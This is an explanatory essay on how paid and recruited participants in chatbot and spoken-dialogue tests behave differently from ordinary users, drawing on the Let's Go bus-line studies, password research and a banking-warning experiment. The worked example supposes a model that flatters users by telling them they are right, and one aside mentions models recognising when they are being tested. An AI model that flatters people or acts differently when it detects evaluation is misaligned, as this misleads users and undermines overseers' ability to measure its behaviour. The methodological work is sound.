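# How paid evaluators' conversations with AI systems differ from ordinary use, and why it matters

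## Who takes part in tests of chatbots, and how being observed changes what they say

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early ones did a single job, such as booking a table. Today's general assistants answer questions, draft letters, write code and respond to people's troubles. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million.

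Outsiders can't easily see how chatbots behave with ordinary users. Companies hold the records and rarely publish them, because customers expect privacy and the data are worth money, as de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) pointed out in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. So a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives bad advice, or whether people come to trust it too much, usually recruits people to talk to it. A commissioned conversation like this takes place because a researcher or company asked for it, usually for pay. Companies also commission conversations before a release, when they have no customers to learn from. Much of what people believe about AI assistants rests on these conversations, and it may or may not hold when people use the same system for their own reasons.

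### Four kinds of participant

Every test is ultimately about organic users, who use a system for their own purposes and whom nobody recruited or pays. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) defines "real users" in nearly the same way, as people with a personal need for what the system offers, whether that is a finished task, enjoyment or company. They stop when they have what they need or decide that the chatbot can't supply it. They reject wrong answers and correct answers that don't meet their need, and they give up on a chatbot that keeps repeating itself.

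Crowdworkers do short tasks for a fee through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. *Is That Clear?*, a November 2026 experiment on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, accepted only people who had completed at least 200 Prolific studies and had an approval rate above 99 per cent, which means that previous researchers had rejected almost none of their work. Participants earned £3 for a median of 17 minutes. The experimenters promised another 20 pence for careful answers, hoping that people would treat the made-up scenarios as their own decisions, but that is a small sum for so much effort. People with 200 studies behind them are experienced research subjects with a record to protect, and it makes sense for them to stop as soon as the task counts as complete.

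Paid testers are employees or contractors who probe a system and report on it until their assignment ends. Their job is to find faults, so they may keep challenging a reply that an ordinary user would ignore.

Volunteer evaluators use sites such as Chatbot Arena, without pay, to compare or try out models. They get free access, some entertainment and a say in which model ranks higher, and they leave when they lose interest. Some ask a question they want answered, while others enter a riddle to see which model gets it wrong. It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether a user wanted an answer or was testing the models.

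People also move between these groups. Eskenazi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to try DialPort, a portal that connects visitors to several conversational systems. Some of the workers later came back without pay because they had found something useful there, and the team counted these return visits as real use.

### Ecological validity

Ecological validity usually means how far a result obtained under test conditions predicts what happens in real use. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something narrower, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object that the cue indicates. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* traces how the meaning changed and criticises the present one as too loose. Specifying how a test resembles real use removes some of that looseness. Wang and colleagues, following the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, separate three dimensions: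 the content that goes into the model, the task it performs, and the context in which the exchange takes place.

De Vries and colleagues' clearest example of a difference in content involves questions about photographs. One stated aim of VQA, a large dataset, was to help visually impaired people, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to "stump" a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21 per cent required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Models built for VQA's questions performed poorly on VizWiz's.

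A participant's task is what they are trying to get done. The crowdworkers who wrote questions about Wikipedia articles for SQuAD, a widely used reading test, were not asking because they wanted to know the answers. De Vries and colleagues found that when researchers assign participants a goal they did not already have, participants copy the wording of their instructions into the conversation.

Context can matter even when content and task are identical. Wang and colleagues sent the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the public chat page and the API, which other software uses to query a model. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers on the chat page, so part of the gap may come from a difference between versions. Either way, someone relying on the API scores would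 overestimate how accurately, on average, the chatbots answer these questions for the public.

### What being studied does to people

An observer effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that they are being watched, recorded or studied. The best-known example is the Hawthorne effect, named after a Western Electric telephone factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933. Output supposedly rose when the lights were turned up and rose again when they were turned down, and the usual explanation was that the workers were responding to the attention. Scholars have since criticised both the studies and the concept, sometimes harshly. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* describes the term as ambiguous and vague but still widely used.

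*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found nineteen studies that set out to measure the effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve showed a statistically significant effect of some kind. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, meaning that if half of an unobserved group would do a thing, about 54 per cent of an observed group would. In the randomised trials alone it was 1.06, with a margin of error that includes no effect. The studies differed so much that McCambridge and colleagues advised caution with any pooled figure. They doubted that a single Hawthorne effect exists; the effects of being observed depend heavily on the task and the setting.

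Individual results are consistent with this. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes an experiment in which households cut their electricity use by 2.7 per cent when they received postcards reminding them that they were in a study of it. *Healthcare Utilization Unchanged in the Control Arm of a Randomized Clinical Trial* reports no change in the control group's use of healthcare.

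A chatbot study resembles a camera more than a supervisor with a clipboard: the recording is silent and nobody is in the room. That makes Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, the more useful comparison. Pooling surveys of people whom researchers had filmed, they found that 48 per cent had noticed the camera and 15 per cent said it had changed their behaviour. These are mostly self-reports, from studies of uneven quality. In six of the studies the reaction weakened as people spent longer on camera, but a crowdworker's session of fifteen minutes may not give it much time to weaken. If awareness of being watched distorts anyone's conversations badly, paid testers are the likeliest, since their employer knows their names and may read every line. Organic users know in principle that a company keeps records, but no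 particular person is waiting for theirs. (Models can sometimes recognise a test too, which researchers call evaluation awareness.)

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that let participants guess what the researcher wants and act accordingly, which they couldn't do just from knowing they were being watched. *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two identical devices, believing that the interviewer had developed one of them. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that one, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. They still preferred it after the researchers made it visibly worse.

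Taking part in a study can change how people respond even when no experimenter is present. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically and differed only in cosmetic details and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77 per cent preferred the "new" one, though these differences affected performance much less than preference. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, found that people who believed they were evaluating a "research-based" keyboard not only rated it higher but also typed better on it. They concluded that fully automating an experiment does not protect it from such effects.

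When economists and political scientists have tried to produce demand effects on purpose, by contrast, they have mostly found small ones or none. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. The results did not change. Even offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis did not consistently change them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed participants in opposite directions in eleven standard tasks and estimated bounds on the effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) found that an ill-intentioned researcher could not use strong hints to wipe out or reverse four well-known findings,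 whether the participants were students in a laboratory, Prolific workers or Mechanical Turk workers. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports similar results from 2,254 people. In a review of the field, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge the potential impact to be limited.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies and finds a small average shift towards the hypothesis, of 0.21 standard deviations. The variation may matter more than the average, since the effect to expect in a new study ranges from a large shift towards the hypothesis (0.89) to a moderate shift away from it (−0.46). Some people apparently do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants.

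One plausible reason the two literatures disagree is that they measure different things. People lose nothing by saying they like the interviewer's gadget, whereas many of the economists' tasks involve choices about money. Personal contact probably matters as well. In *The good-subject effect*, a laboratory experiment in which 100 participants heard the supposed hypothesis beforehand, their tendency to confirm it depended on how they felt about the experiment or the experimenter. The researcher Gaurav Sood suggests another explanation in a blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). Online participants may barely read the instructions, in which case a hint about the hypothesis will not influence them. If so, the small effects are no reassurance about chatbot studies, because the same inattentive people are writing the messages. The 2017 working paper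 by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, which covers about 19,000 participants, lends this some support, since sensitivity to demand varied with how attentive people were.

Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring results do not show that demand leaves misbehaviour rates unaffected. They tested whether demand changes the difference between two groups in the same experiment, and a habit that both groups share cancels out of that difference. The habit would still affect a misbehaviour rate, the share of conversations in which a model does some specified undesired thing, because that is a level rather than a difference. In tests of chatbots, then, demand probably affects people's verdicts more than their messages, and most of all among paid testers who know the developers. Volunteers who have come to try the latest model may be swayed by the word "new". Crowdworkers, who never meet anyone, are probably the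 least affected.

Crowdworkers have a different problem. They do just enough to be paid, which psychologists call satisficing. Eskenazi and colleagues explain that the platform rewards workers for finishing and offers nothing extra for getting the right result or giving the system more information. In a recorded exchange they reproduce, a paid user asks a restaurant service for Eritrean food, is told that the system is searching for any kind of food, and agrees. They contrast this with an indignant reply from a "real" user, but they wrote that reply themselves, so the comparison illustrates their argument without testing it. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also reports satisficing among human participants, who repeated a writing style experiment that had earlier used a language model to play the user. The people and the simulated users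 behaved very differently.

Researchers use filters and minimums to screen out the laziest participants. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots shift each other's opinions, paid $3 for at least ten minutes of chat and five messages, and excluded anyone whose messages averaged fewer than 40 characters. Such minimums introduce another distortion, because people keep chatting for the pay. Ordinary users who find a chatbot dull leave after one reply, so ordinary use contains many short, failed conversations that a ten-minute minimum turns into longer ones. Once crowdworkers reach the minimum, they have little reason to continue, while someone with a real problem may write dozens more messages. Paid testers have a reason to continue for as long as their assignment lasts.

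The last mechanism, hiding sensitive matters, is the hardest to measure, because a transcript doesn't show which subjects someone decided not to raise. Survey researchers know that people skip questions that might expose them. A crowdworker who has agreed to let a university read the conversation has an obvious reason to leave out a debt, an illness or an affair, and so does a tester whose employer will read it. Ordinary users hold things back too, but a person who wants advice about a debt has to mention it. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform that records pauses and deletions while people type, because finished transcripts reveal little about what they wrote and then removed. That would help detect subjects people began to write about and then deleted, but not those they never typed.

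### Splitting a gap in two

A model may misbehave more often in a test than in ordinary use because the test contained more of the topics on which the model tends to go wrong, or because people behaved differently on the same topics. We can separate these two effects with simple arithmetic.

Sort the conversations into topics. Let w(k) be the share of conversations on topic k, and r(k) the misbehaviour rate within that topic. The overall rate is the sum over all topics:

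R = Σ w(k) · r(k)

Write T for the test and O for organic use. The gap between them is then

R_T − R_O = Σ [w_T(k) − w_O(k)] · r_O(k) + Σ w_T(k) · [r_T(k) − r_O(k)]

The first sum, the mix difference, uses the organic rates to measure how much of the gap comes from the test having different shares of topics. The second, the within-topic difference, is the part of the gap that remains when topic is held fixed. (Multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms in w_T · r_O and leaves R_T − R_O.) In the comparison between API and chat page, both sides received the same questions, so the first sum was zero and the second accounted for the whole gap of 3.4 points.

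This example uses invented numbers to compare 1,000 conversations from ordinary use with 1,000 from test participants. Both sets cover everyday tasks and personal troubles. The model sometimes flatters people by telling them they are right when they are not. In ordinary use, people with personal troubles write at length and argue their side, and the model flatters 10 per cent of them. The test participants have no real trouble to discuss and stop early, so the model flatters only 4 per cent.

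| Invented figures | Organic conversations | Organic rate | Organic cases | Test conversations | Test rate | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 900 | 1% | 9 | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Personal troubles | 100 | 10% | 10 | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.9% | 19 | 1,000 | 2.2% | 22 |

The test's estimate of 2.2 per cent is close to the true figure of 1.9 only because two large errors nearly cancel. The mix difference is (0.6 − 0.9) × 1 + (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = +2.7 percentage points, and the within-topic difference is 0.6 × (1 − 1) + 0.4 × (4 − 10) = −2.4 points.

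In this example, reweighting the test to match the organic topic shares doubles the error, from 0.3 percentage points to 0.6. Nine hundred everyday conversations at 1 per cent give 9 cases, and 100 personal ones at 4 per cent give 4, which makes 13 in 1,000, or 1.3 per cent. Reweighting removes the difference in topic mix, but it can't change the model's rate on personal troubles, which is still 4 per cent where it should be 10. That shortfall now contributes 0.1 × (4 − 10) = −0.6 points instead of −2.4, because personal troubles make up a tenth of the reweighted set rather than four tenths. The total error was smaller before reweighting because the errors from the topic mix and the shortfall largely cancelled out.

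The split also depends on how narrow the topics are. "Personal troubles" covers both a participant who makes up a quarrel with a flatmate and a user going through a divorce. Separate topics for quarrels and divorces would move some of the difference from the second sum to the first. Reweighting could then correct for it, but only if the test included some conversations about divorce.

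## A telephone bus-timetable service tested by recruited callers and by passengers

Let's Go was a telephone service that gave callers Pittsburgh bus times through spoken conversation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to study how elderly people and non-native English speakers use systems that talk. Raux, Langner, Bohus and colleagues report in *Let's Go Public!* that managers at the Port Authority of Allegheny County, which runs the city's buses, rang the experimental system in autumn 2004 and thought their customers could use it. From March 2005 it answered timetable enquiries in the evenings and overnight, after the human operators had gone home. Callers at those hours had previously heard a recording telling them to try again in business hours. Eskenazi and colleagues report that the service handled more than 170,000 conversations over eleven years.

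The passengers were ordinary users who needed bus times. The researchers could also ask recruited callers to use the same software, so differences between the two sets of calls can't come from differences between systems. Unlike the owners of commercial telephone services, the Carnegie Mellon team shared their data, and *Let's Go Lab*, by Eskenazi, Black and colleagues, invited outsiders to run experiments on the live line.

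The system needed a departure stop, a destination and a travel time to look up a bus, and it could also use a route number. It asked for missing details one at a time and read each answer back for the caller to confirm. The laboratory version had let callers speak more freely but worked badly in poor conditions, so the team made the public version stricter.

Even so, the public was much harder to understand than the team's earlier test callers. In more controlled conditions, the speech recogniser's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, had been 17 per cent for native speakers and 43 per cent for non-native speakers. In the first three weeks with passengers it was 68 per cent. Some passengers rang from the street, others from rooms with a loud television or a crying baby. When Raux and colleagues left out background noise and remarks meant for someone else in the room,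 the rate was still 60 per cent.

### Students and passengers on the same line

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) set out to measure the difference directly in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*. They first surveyed fifteen published experiments to find out how researchers usually ran their tests, then did the same. In the usual setup, students or colleagues did fixed tasks in a fixed order in a quiet room, and were paid for taking part, with no bonus for succeeding. Anything unusual about the recruited calls therefore probably affected much of the other research from those years.

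Ai and colleagues recruited 39 native speakers of American English from the University of Pittsburgh, who came to a laboratory and used a landline. Each person had two minutes to get used to the system and was then asked to make three calls, each about a different trip, which should have produced 117 calls. Maps and pictures showed the trips, because written instructions might have influenced how people phrased their requests. The researchers dropped calls in which someone asked about more than one trip, which left 102. They also used all 200 calls that passengers made on four days.

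| | Recruited callers (102 calls) | Passengers (200 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls completed, by an automatic count | 80.7% | 67% |
| First utterances with only background noise | 2% | 20% |
| Reply to "What can I do for you?" | Often a departure place or destination | Mostly a bus route number |
| Words per utterance and turns per call | More | Fewer |
| Speaking rate | Faster | Slower |
| Requests for help, use of the keypad, interruptions | Fewer | More |

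The opening replies may be the most useful result here. A passenger who opens with "28X" already knows which bus to take and wants to know when it comes. For their assigned trips, the recruited callers had to find out how to get from one place to another, which many passengers weren't asking about.

Some of the differences would lead a designer to build a different system. Passengers asked for help more often but also interrupted more, so they would miss the end of a long help message that a student in a laboratory might listen to in full. In *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006), the Let's Go team had already reported that passengers cut in as soon as they heard "Sorry, I didn't catch that", and so missed the advice that came next. The team removed the apology, shortened the messages and added more specific advice, such as a suggestion to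 speak louder. Calls then recovered on the next turn from 24.1 per cent of misunderstandings, up from 19.8 per cent.

Ai and colleagues found no difference in the overall structure of the dialogue. Passengers and recruited callers supplied information about equally often, and the system requested and confirmed items about equally often with both. The researchers concluded that a simulated caller that only chooses between types of action, such as giving information or answering yes or no, would turn out much the same whichever set of calls its developers trained it on. That seems a little generous, because the recruited callers gave significantly more yes/no answers and made fewer utterances that the system couldn't classify. They also did less relative to the system, which the researchers themselves describe as more passive.

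The gap in completion is 13.7 percentage points. If we treat every call as independent, that is about 2.7 standard errors (a standard error measures how much a figure would vary by luck between samples), so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the gap is hard to interpret, because the automatic count marked a call as complete if the system had looked something up and told the caller the result, even when the result was that it did not cover the route. When Raux and colleagues checked a sample of completed calls by hand, 79 per cent were real successes.

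Also, a tenth of all calls in the service's first year ended before the caller spoke. If the same was true of these 200 calls, and Ai and colleagues did not exclude the silent ones, then callers spoke in 180 of them. The 134 completed calls would be 74 per cent of those, which would cut the gap by about half. However, one of the three assigned trips required a change of bus, which the system was not designed to handle, so the recruited callers might have done even better with ordinary trips.

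Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006) had already found a similar contrast in another bus timetable service. Their paper, *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests and long-term pilot studies*, compared usability tests with thirty months of real use and reported highly significant differences in help requests, interruptions, silences and requests to repeat. Explicit requests to quit differed most, at 65 per cent in one setting and 3 per cent in the other. Early real use also differed significantly from later real use, so even a test that matched a service's first callers might be a poor guide to its callers a year later.

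### A ranking that reversed

In the Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010, the system that did best in the test was not the best in use. This is a problem for developers, who can accept a test that makes every system look a bit too good only if it still identifies the system that is best in use.

Four teams entered systems for the Let's Go task, one of which was the existing Let's Go system. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a control test followed by a live one. In the control test, a web page showed callers a trip, mostly in pictures, and a number to ring. There were eight trips, and each caller spoke to each system twice. The callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world, and most did not know Pittsburgh. SYS2, a graduate student's class project, had connection problems and did worse than the others, so the organisers kept it off the public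 line. The other three systems took turns answering passengers' calls in July and August 2010, two days at a time, for fourteen days each.

This time researchers judged every call by hand. They counted a call as a success if the caller got the right timetable or was correctly told that there was no suitable bus. They left out calls in which the caller never spoke. Standard errors, in percentage points, are in brackets.

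| System | Completion, control | Completion, live | Word error rate, control | Word error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | 27.5% | 35.7% |

SYS3 beat SYS4 with the researchers and lost to it with the passengers. To see whether luck could explain this, divide each gap by its own standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

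Control: 89.4 − 74.6 = 14.8 points; √(3.6² + 4.8²) = 6.0; 14.8 / 6.0 ≈ 2.5

Live: 64.6 − 71.9 = −7.3 points; √(2.3² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.9; −7.3 / 2.9 ≈ −2.5

If the two systems were equally good, a gap of 2.5 standard errors would occur in about one of every eighty comparisons. Here it occurred in both tests, in opposite directions. The swing from one test to the other is 22.1 points, or about 3.3 standard errors. These figures are approximate because they treat calls as independent, although each researcher called each system twice. They also don't account for this pair having the most striking result of the three possible pairs. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for a swing that large. Anyone who chose a system based on the control test would have installed SYS3, and about seven more passengers in every hundred would have failed to get a correct answer than with SYS4.

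The control test also gave one team a misleading idea of how much it had improved on the existing service. The organisers did not reveal which team had built which system, but Thomson, Yu and colleagues report in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge* that their Cambridge system's success rate in control tests was 24.5 per cent higher than that of the original Let's Go. This matches the 24.5-point gap between SYS3 and SYS1. The gap with passengers was 4.3 points, about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

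### Why SYS3 lost its lead

Black and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to speech recognition. SYS3 and SYS4 had nearly the same word error rate when the researchers called. Both rates were higher when passengers called, but SYS3's rose much more. In all three systems, calls with more word errors were less likely to succeed.

Black and colleagues suggest that passengers were so much harder for SYS3 to recognise because of differences in how the systems asked their questions. SYS4 was the most system-led of the three, always collecting one item at a time. It was evidently AT&T's entry, since Williams gives the same count of 742 calls in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*. When that system asked for a route, it could recognise only route names and a handful of commands such as "go back". Limiting the possible answers reduces the chances of error, and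 narrow questions get short replies. Passengers used 1.63 words per turn with SYS4 and 2.22 with SYS3. The researchers may have given tidy answers however the question was put. If so, SYS4's strictness helped little in the control test, where its calls averaged 154 seconds against 96 for SYS3.

AT&T's system also opened by asking for the bus route, which most passengers in Ai and colleagues' study wanted to say anyway. That may have helped too, though nobody tested it.

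An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. In August and September 2005, Raux and colleagues varied the first question that passengers heard, with about a thousand calls for each version. When the system asked for a bus number or departure place, it failed to understand 32 per cent of first replies. When it asked "What can I do for you?", it failed to understand 53 per cent. Yet the completion rates were 54.9 per cent with the narrow question and 51.5 per cent with the open one, a difference that was not statistically significant. So an open question can cause many more misunderstandings at the start of a call without greatly reducing completion. However, the experiment changed only the opening, and the system returned to the narrow question after two failures. SYS4 was strict throughout, so its advantage could have been larger.

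Black and colleagues' counts also make it possible to work out how the calls failed.

| Failures per 100 calls | SYS3, control | SYS3, live | SYS4, control | SYS4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1.3 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Wrongly told that there was no bus or that the route was not covered | 0 | 17.9 | 0 | 11.0 |
| Wrong timetable information | 9.3 | 3.5 | 15.7 | 6.0 |

The researchers never encountered the failure in the middle row with either system, although they received only about 19 replies of this kind in total. It was SYS3's most common failure with passengers. An automatic measure like the one Ai and colleagues used would have counted all of these calls as complete. By that measure, SYS3 would have dropped from 98.7 to 86.0 per cent, about half of its real fall. Ai and colleagues could have underestimated the gap between students and passengers for the same reason.

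Wrong timetables, however, were less common among passengers than among recruited callers. This fits Eskenazi and colleagues' view that people with a real need don't accept a wrong answer. A researcher abroad asking about a street corner in Pittsburgh may not notice that the system has picked a different corner. But the way calls were judged could also have contributed to the difference. In a control call, the assigned trip determines the right answer, but in a live call someone has to work out from the recording what the passenger wanted, and may miss an error that the passenger also missed.

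Recruited callers stayed on the line longer than passengers did, both in Ai and colleagues' study and with all three systems in the Challenge. These results don't support Eskenazi and colleagues' further argument that paid users will abandon their original goal if pursuing it means a longer conversation. The mismatch may come from how people are paid, since a student who has already come to the laboratory loses much less by trying again than a crowdworker does.

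Williams used the passengers' calls to check another laboratory finding. Most systems act on the speech recogniser's best guess. AT&T's system instead kept a probability for each possible answer and updated it during the call, which had made systems more robust in laboratory studies. With passengers, this technique raised accuracy for routes (from 50.6 to 52.6 per cent) and dates (71.7 to 80.3), but lowered it for places (59.3 to 55.7) and times (51.0 to 40.1). In *Challenges and Opportunities for State Tracking in Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems*, an analysis of two public deployments, Williams called the results "quite mixed".

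Some of these problems came from the system rather than the passengers. Williams traced the trouble with times to a programming error, which could have done the same harm in a laboratory. The trouble with places came partly from the wrong assumption that people would ask more often for places with more bus stops. The system therefore treated the airport, which has one stop, as an unlikely destination, but many callers asked for it. Williams could have used records of earlier Let's Go calls to estimate how likely each place was, but chose to test whether the system could work without them.

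### People, task and surroundings

Recruited callers differed from passengers in who they were, what they wanted and where they were calling from, and any of these could have caused the gaps between the two groups.

Who calls can greatly affect how well the system performs. In the team's early controlled tests, the word error rate was 26 percentage points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Ai and colleagues recruited only native speakers, from a university, while anyone in Pittsburgh could call the public line. The Challenge's control callers were even less like the public, because they were researchers who worked on spoken dialogue systems.

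The two groups' tasks differed in more than wording. Passengers asked about routes that Let's Go did not cover, even though a recording listed the covered ones before the call began. The previous section calls this a mix difference, because passengers' calls contained a larger share of requests that the system could not meet. Some passengers hung up because their bus had arrived, and a researcher going through the records would count those calls as failures. Others hung up after several misunderstandings and rang straight back, so one enquiry became a failed call followed by perhaps a successful one.

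A landline in a quiet room offers about the easiest conditions for recognising telephone speech. Differences in surroundings probably explain most of the gap between 2 and 20 per cent in empty first utterances.

Most of the other differences could come from any of the three. For example, passengers may have interrupted more because they were in a hurry, or because they had used the service before and knew what was coming. They may also have interrupted less often than the system recorded. Ai and colleagues counted interruptions automatically from the system's logs, so some of them may have been background noise, such as traffic. When Raux and colleagues had listened to 102 earlier calls from passengers, they found that in 52 per cent of them the system had wrongly broken off its own turn, typically because it mistook a noise or a murmured "uh-huh" for an interruption.

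Neither study can separate these causes, because people, task and surroundings always changed together. Collecting more calls of each kind would measure the combined difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much each cause contributed. To find that out, researchers would need some of the missing combinations, such as students ringing about an assigned trip from a noisy bus stop, or regular passengers ringing about their own journeys from a quiet room. The recruited callers also knew they were taking part in a study, which may have changed how they behaved, and the studies can't separate that effect from the others.

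If noise is the cause, a researcher can fix the problem by having the same students call from the street. That won't help if the assigned trips are the cause, in which case the researcher should ask people to enquire about journeys they actually mean to make.

An Italian field trial of a railway information line comes closer to isolating the effect of the task, because the same people made all the calls. *Dialogos* describes 493 recruits, chosen to match the regional spread of Telecom Italia's customers. In the first call they followed a set scenario. Over three calls they got better at using the system, and the share of calls that failed because of their own errors fell from 19.1 to 14.3 and then 12.0 per cent. The share that failed because of the system's shortcomings fell from 12.5 to 10.3 per cent in the second call but rose to 16.8 per cent in the third, partly because people were now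 asking about cities that were not in the database.

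## Passwords and web searches: what an assigned task changes

The callers, the task and the surroundings all changed at once in the comparisons of bus calls. Studies of passwords, online banking and web searches come closer to isolating the effect of assigning a task. In some of them, the same people did both an assigned task and one of their own. In another, everyone did the same task, but only some had anything to lose.

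### Passwords made for a study

People who invent a password for a study have nothing to protect with it. Security researchers use such passwords because organisations rarely let anyone study real ones. The most direct check is to compare study passwords with the same people's real ones, which researchers did for 645 participants who all used one password system. Some took part online and others in a laboratory, and some learned beforehand that the study was about passwords. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) summarises the finding that the study passwords had some problems but were a reasonable approximation to real ones if used carefully.

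Mazurek and colleagues studied a much larger set of real passwords, from all 25,459 people with active accounts at Carnegie Mellon University. These passwords guarded email, payroll, grades and health records. An ageing login system stored them in a form that the university could decrypt, which most systems avoid. The researchers never saw a password. They wrote analysis programs, which the university's security staff checked and ran on an isolated computer, and received only the overall results.

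To measure password strength, they simulated attackers. A cracking program learns from known passwords which strings and patterns are common, then guesses in order of likelihood. "PassW0rd!", for example, follows the pattern capital, three lowercase letters, capital, digit, two lowercase letters, symbol. The later the program guesses a password, the stronger that password is. The program stopped after more than 360 trillion guesses. One simulated attacker had learned only from public material, such as dictionaries and leaked passwords, while another had also learned from 35,000 of the university's own passwords.

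The university required at least eight characters, including an uppercase letter, a lowercase letter, a digit and a symbol, and banned dictionary words. Workers on Mechanical Turk made passwords under the same rules, on a site that imitated the university's as closely as possible. Other workers had followed similar rules in an earlier study, but with a dictionary of banned words about twelve times as large. The researchers also took passwords from five leaks from real websites, keeping only those that happened to meet the university's rules. The table includes three of these leaks.

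| Share of passwords guessed | Public attacker, first billion guesses | Public attacker, by the end | Informed attacker, first billion guesses | Informed attacker, by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, real | 4.4% | 44.0% | 6.4% | 48.7% |
| Paid imitation of the university | 6.3% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 54.1% |
| Paid, larger dictionary | 3.7% | 42.8% | 7.7% | 43.1% |
| RockYou leak | 3.6% | 47.3% | 5.0% | 49.4% |
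| Yahoo! Voices leak | 2.7% | 37.7% | 4.9% | 39.7% |
| Gawker leak | 8.3% | 79.1% | 10.7% | 73.3% |

The workers' passwords were slightly weaker than the real ones. The gap was proportionally largest among the weakest passwords, where the informed attacker guessed nearly twice as many of the workers' passwords as real ones in the first billion tries. Mazurek and colleagues suspect that a study can reproduce only part of the effort people put into protecting something valuable. But the workers also weren't the university's staff and students, and that alone could affect password strength. Within the university, people in the computer science school were only 55 per cent as likely as those in the business school to have a password guessed at any given point.

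The study with the larger dictionary came closer than the imitation to matching the real passwords' resistance to the public attacker, even though its rules were less like the university's. Its dictionary check rejected at least one password from 35 per cent of participants, compared with 14 per cent in the imitation. The stricter check may have partly made up for participants' lower effort. If so, a researcher who saw only the close match would have credited them with more care than they took.

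The leaked passwords came from organic users, yet they were a less dependable guide. With the informed attacker, the final figure for each paid set was within 6 percentage points of the true figure. Across the five leaks, the figure ranged from 9 points too low to 25 too high. The two least accurate leaks, Gawker and the consultancy Stratfor, included only passwords that someone had already cracked. RockYou, a gaming website, came closer than either paid set, but only about one in 770 of its passwords met the university's rules, and people who choose a complicated password without having to are unusual. Those passwords averaged 12.6 characters, against 10.7 for the university and for both paid sets. Nobody could have known which leak to trust without the university's real passwords for comparison.

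In another test, Mazurek and colleagues gave one attacker 3,000 of the university's passwords to learn from and a second attacker 3,000 from the paid participants, in addition to the public material. The two attackers did about equally well against the real passwords, which also suggests that people paid to invent a password use much the same patterns as people protecting their own accounts.

Researchers often want to know whether a paid study would rank different password rules correctly. These results don't settle this, because nearly all the real passwords followed a single set of rules, leaving no ranking to check against. The bus systems are a reason for caution, since the one that did best with recruited callers did not do best with passengers.

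### Playing a doctor or using one's own bank account

An experiment on online banking kept the task almost constant and changed whose money seemed to be at risk. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) paid 67 customers of one bank $25 each to do simple tasks on the bank's website, such as checking whether the number of pennies in an account balance was odd or even. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the other 39 played a doctor and used a test account. Twenty of those 39 also read that the doctor wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands.

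Software on the laptop then made the bank's login page look less and less safe, although the connection was secure throughout. First the signs of an encrypted connection disappeared. At the next login, a maintenance notice replaced the personal picture that the bank shows customers to prove the site is genuine. Finally, a full-page browser warning advised people to leave. The researchers recorded who entered a password anyway.

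| Entered the password despite | Role-play | Role-play with security reminder | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Missing picture | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

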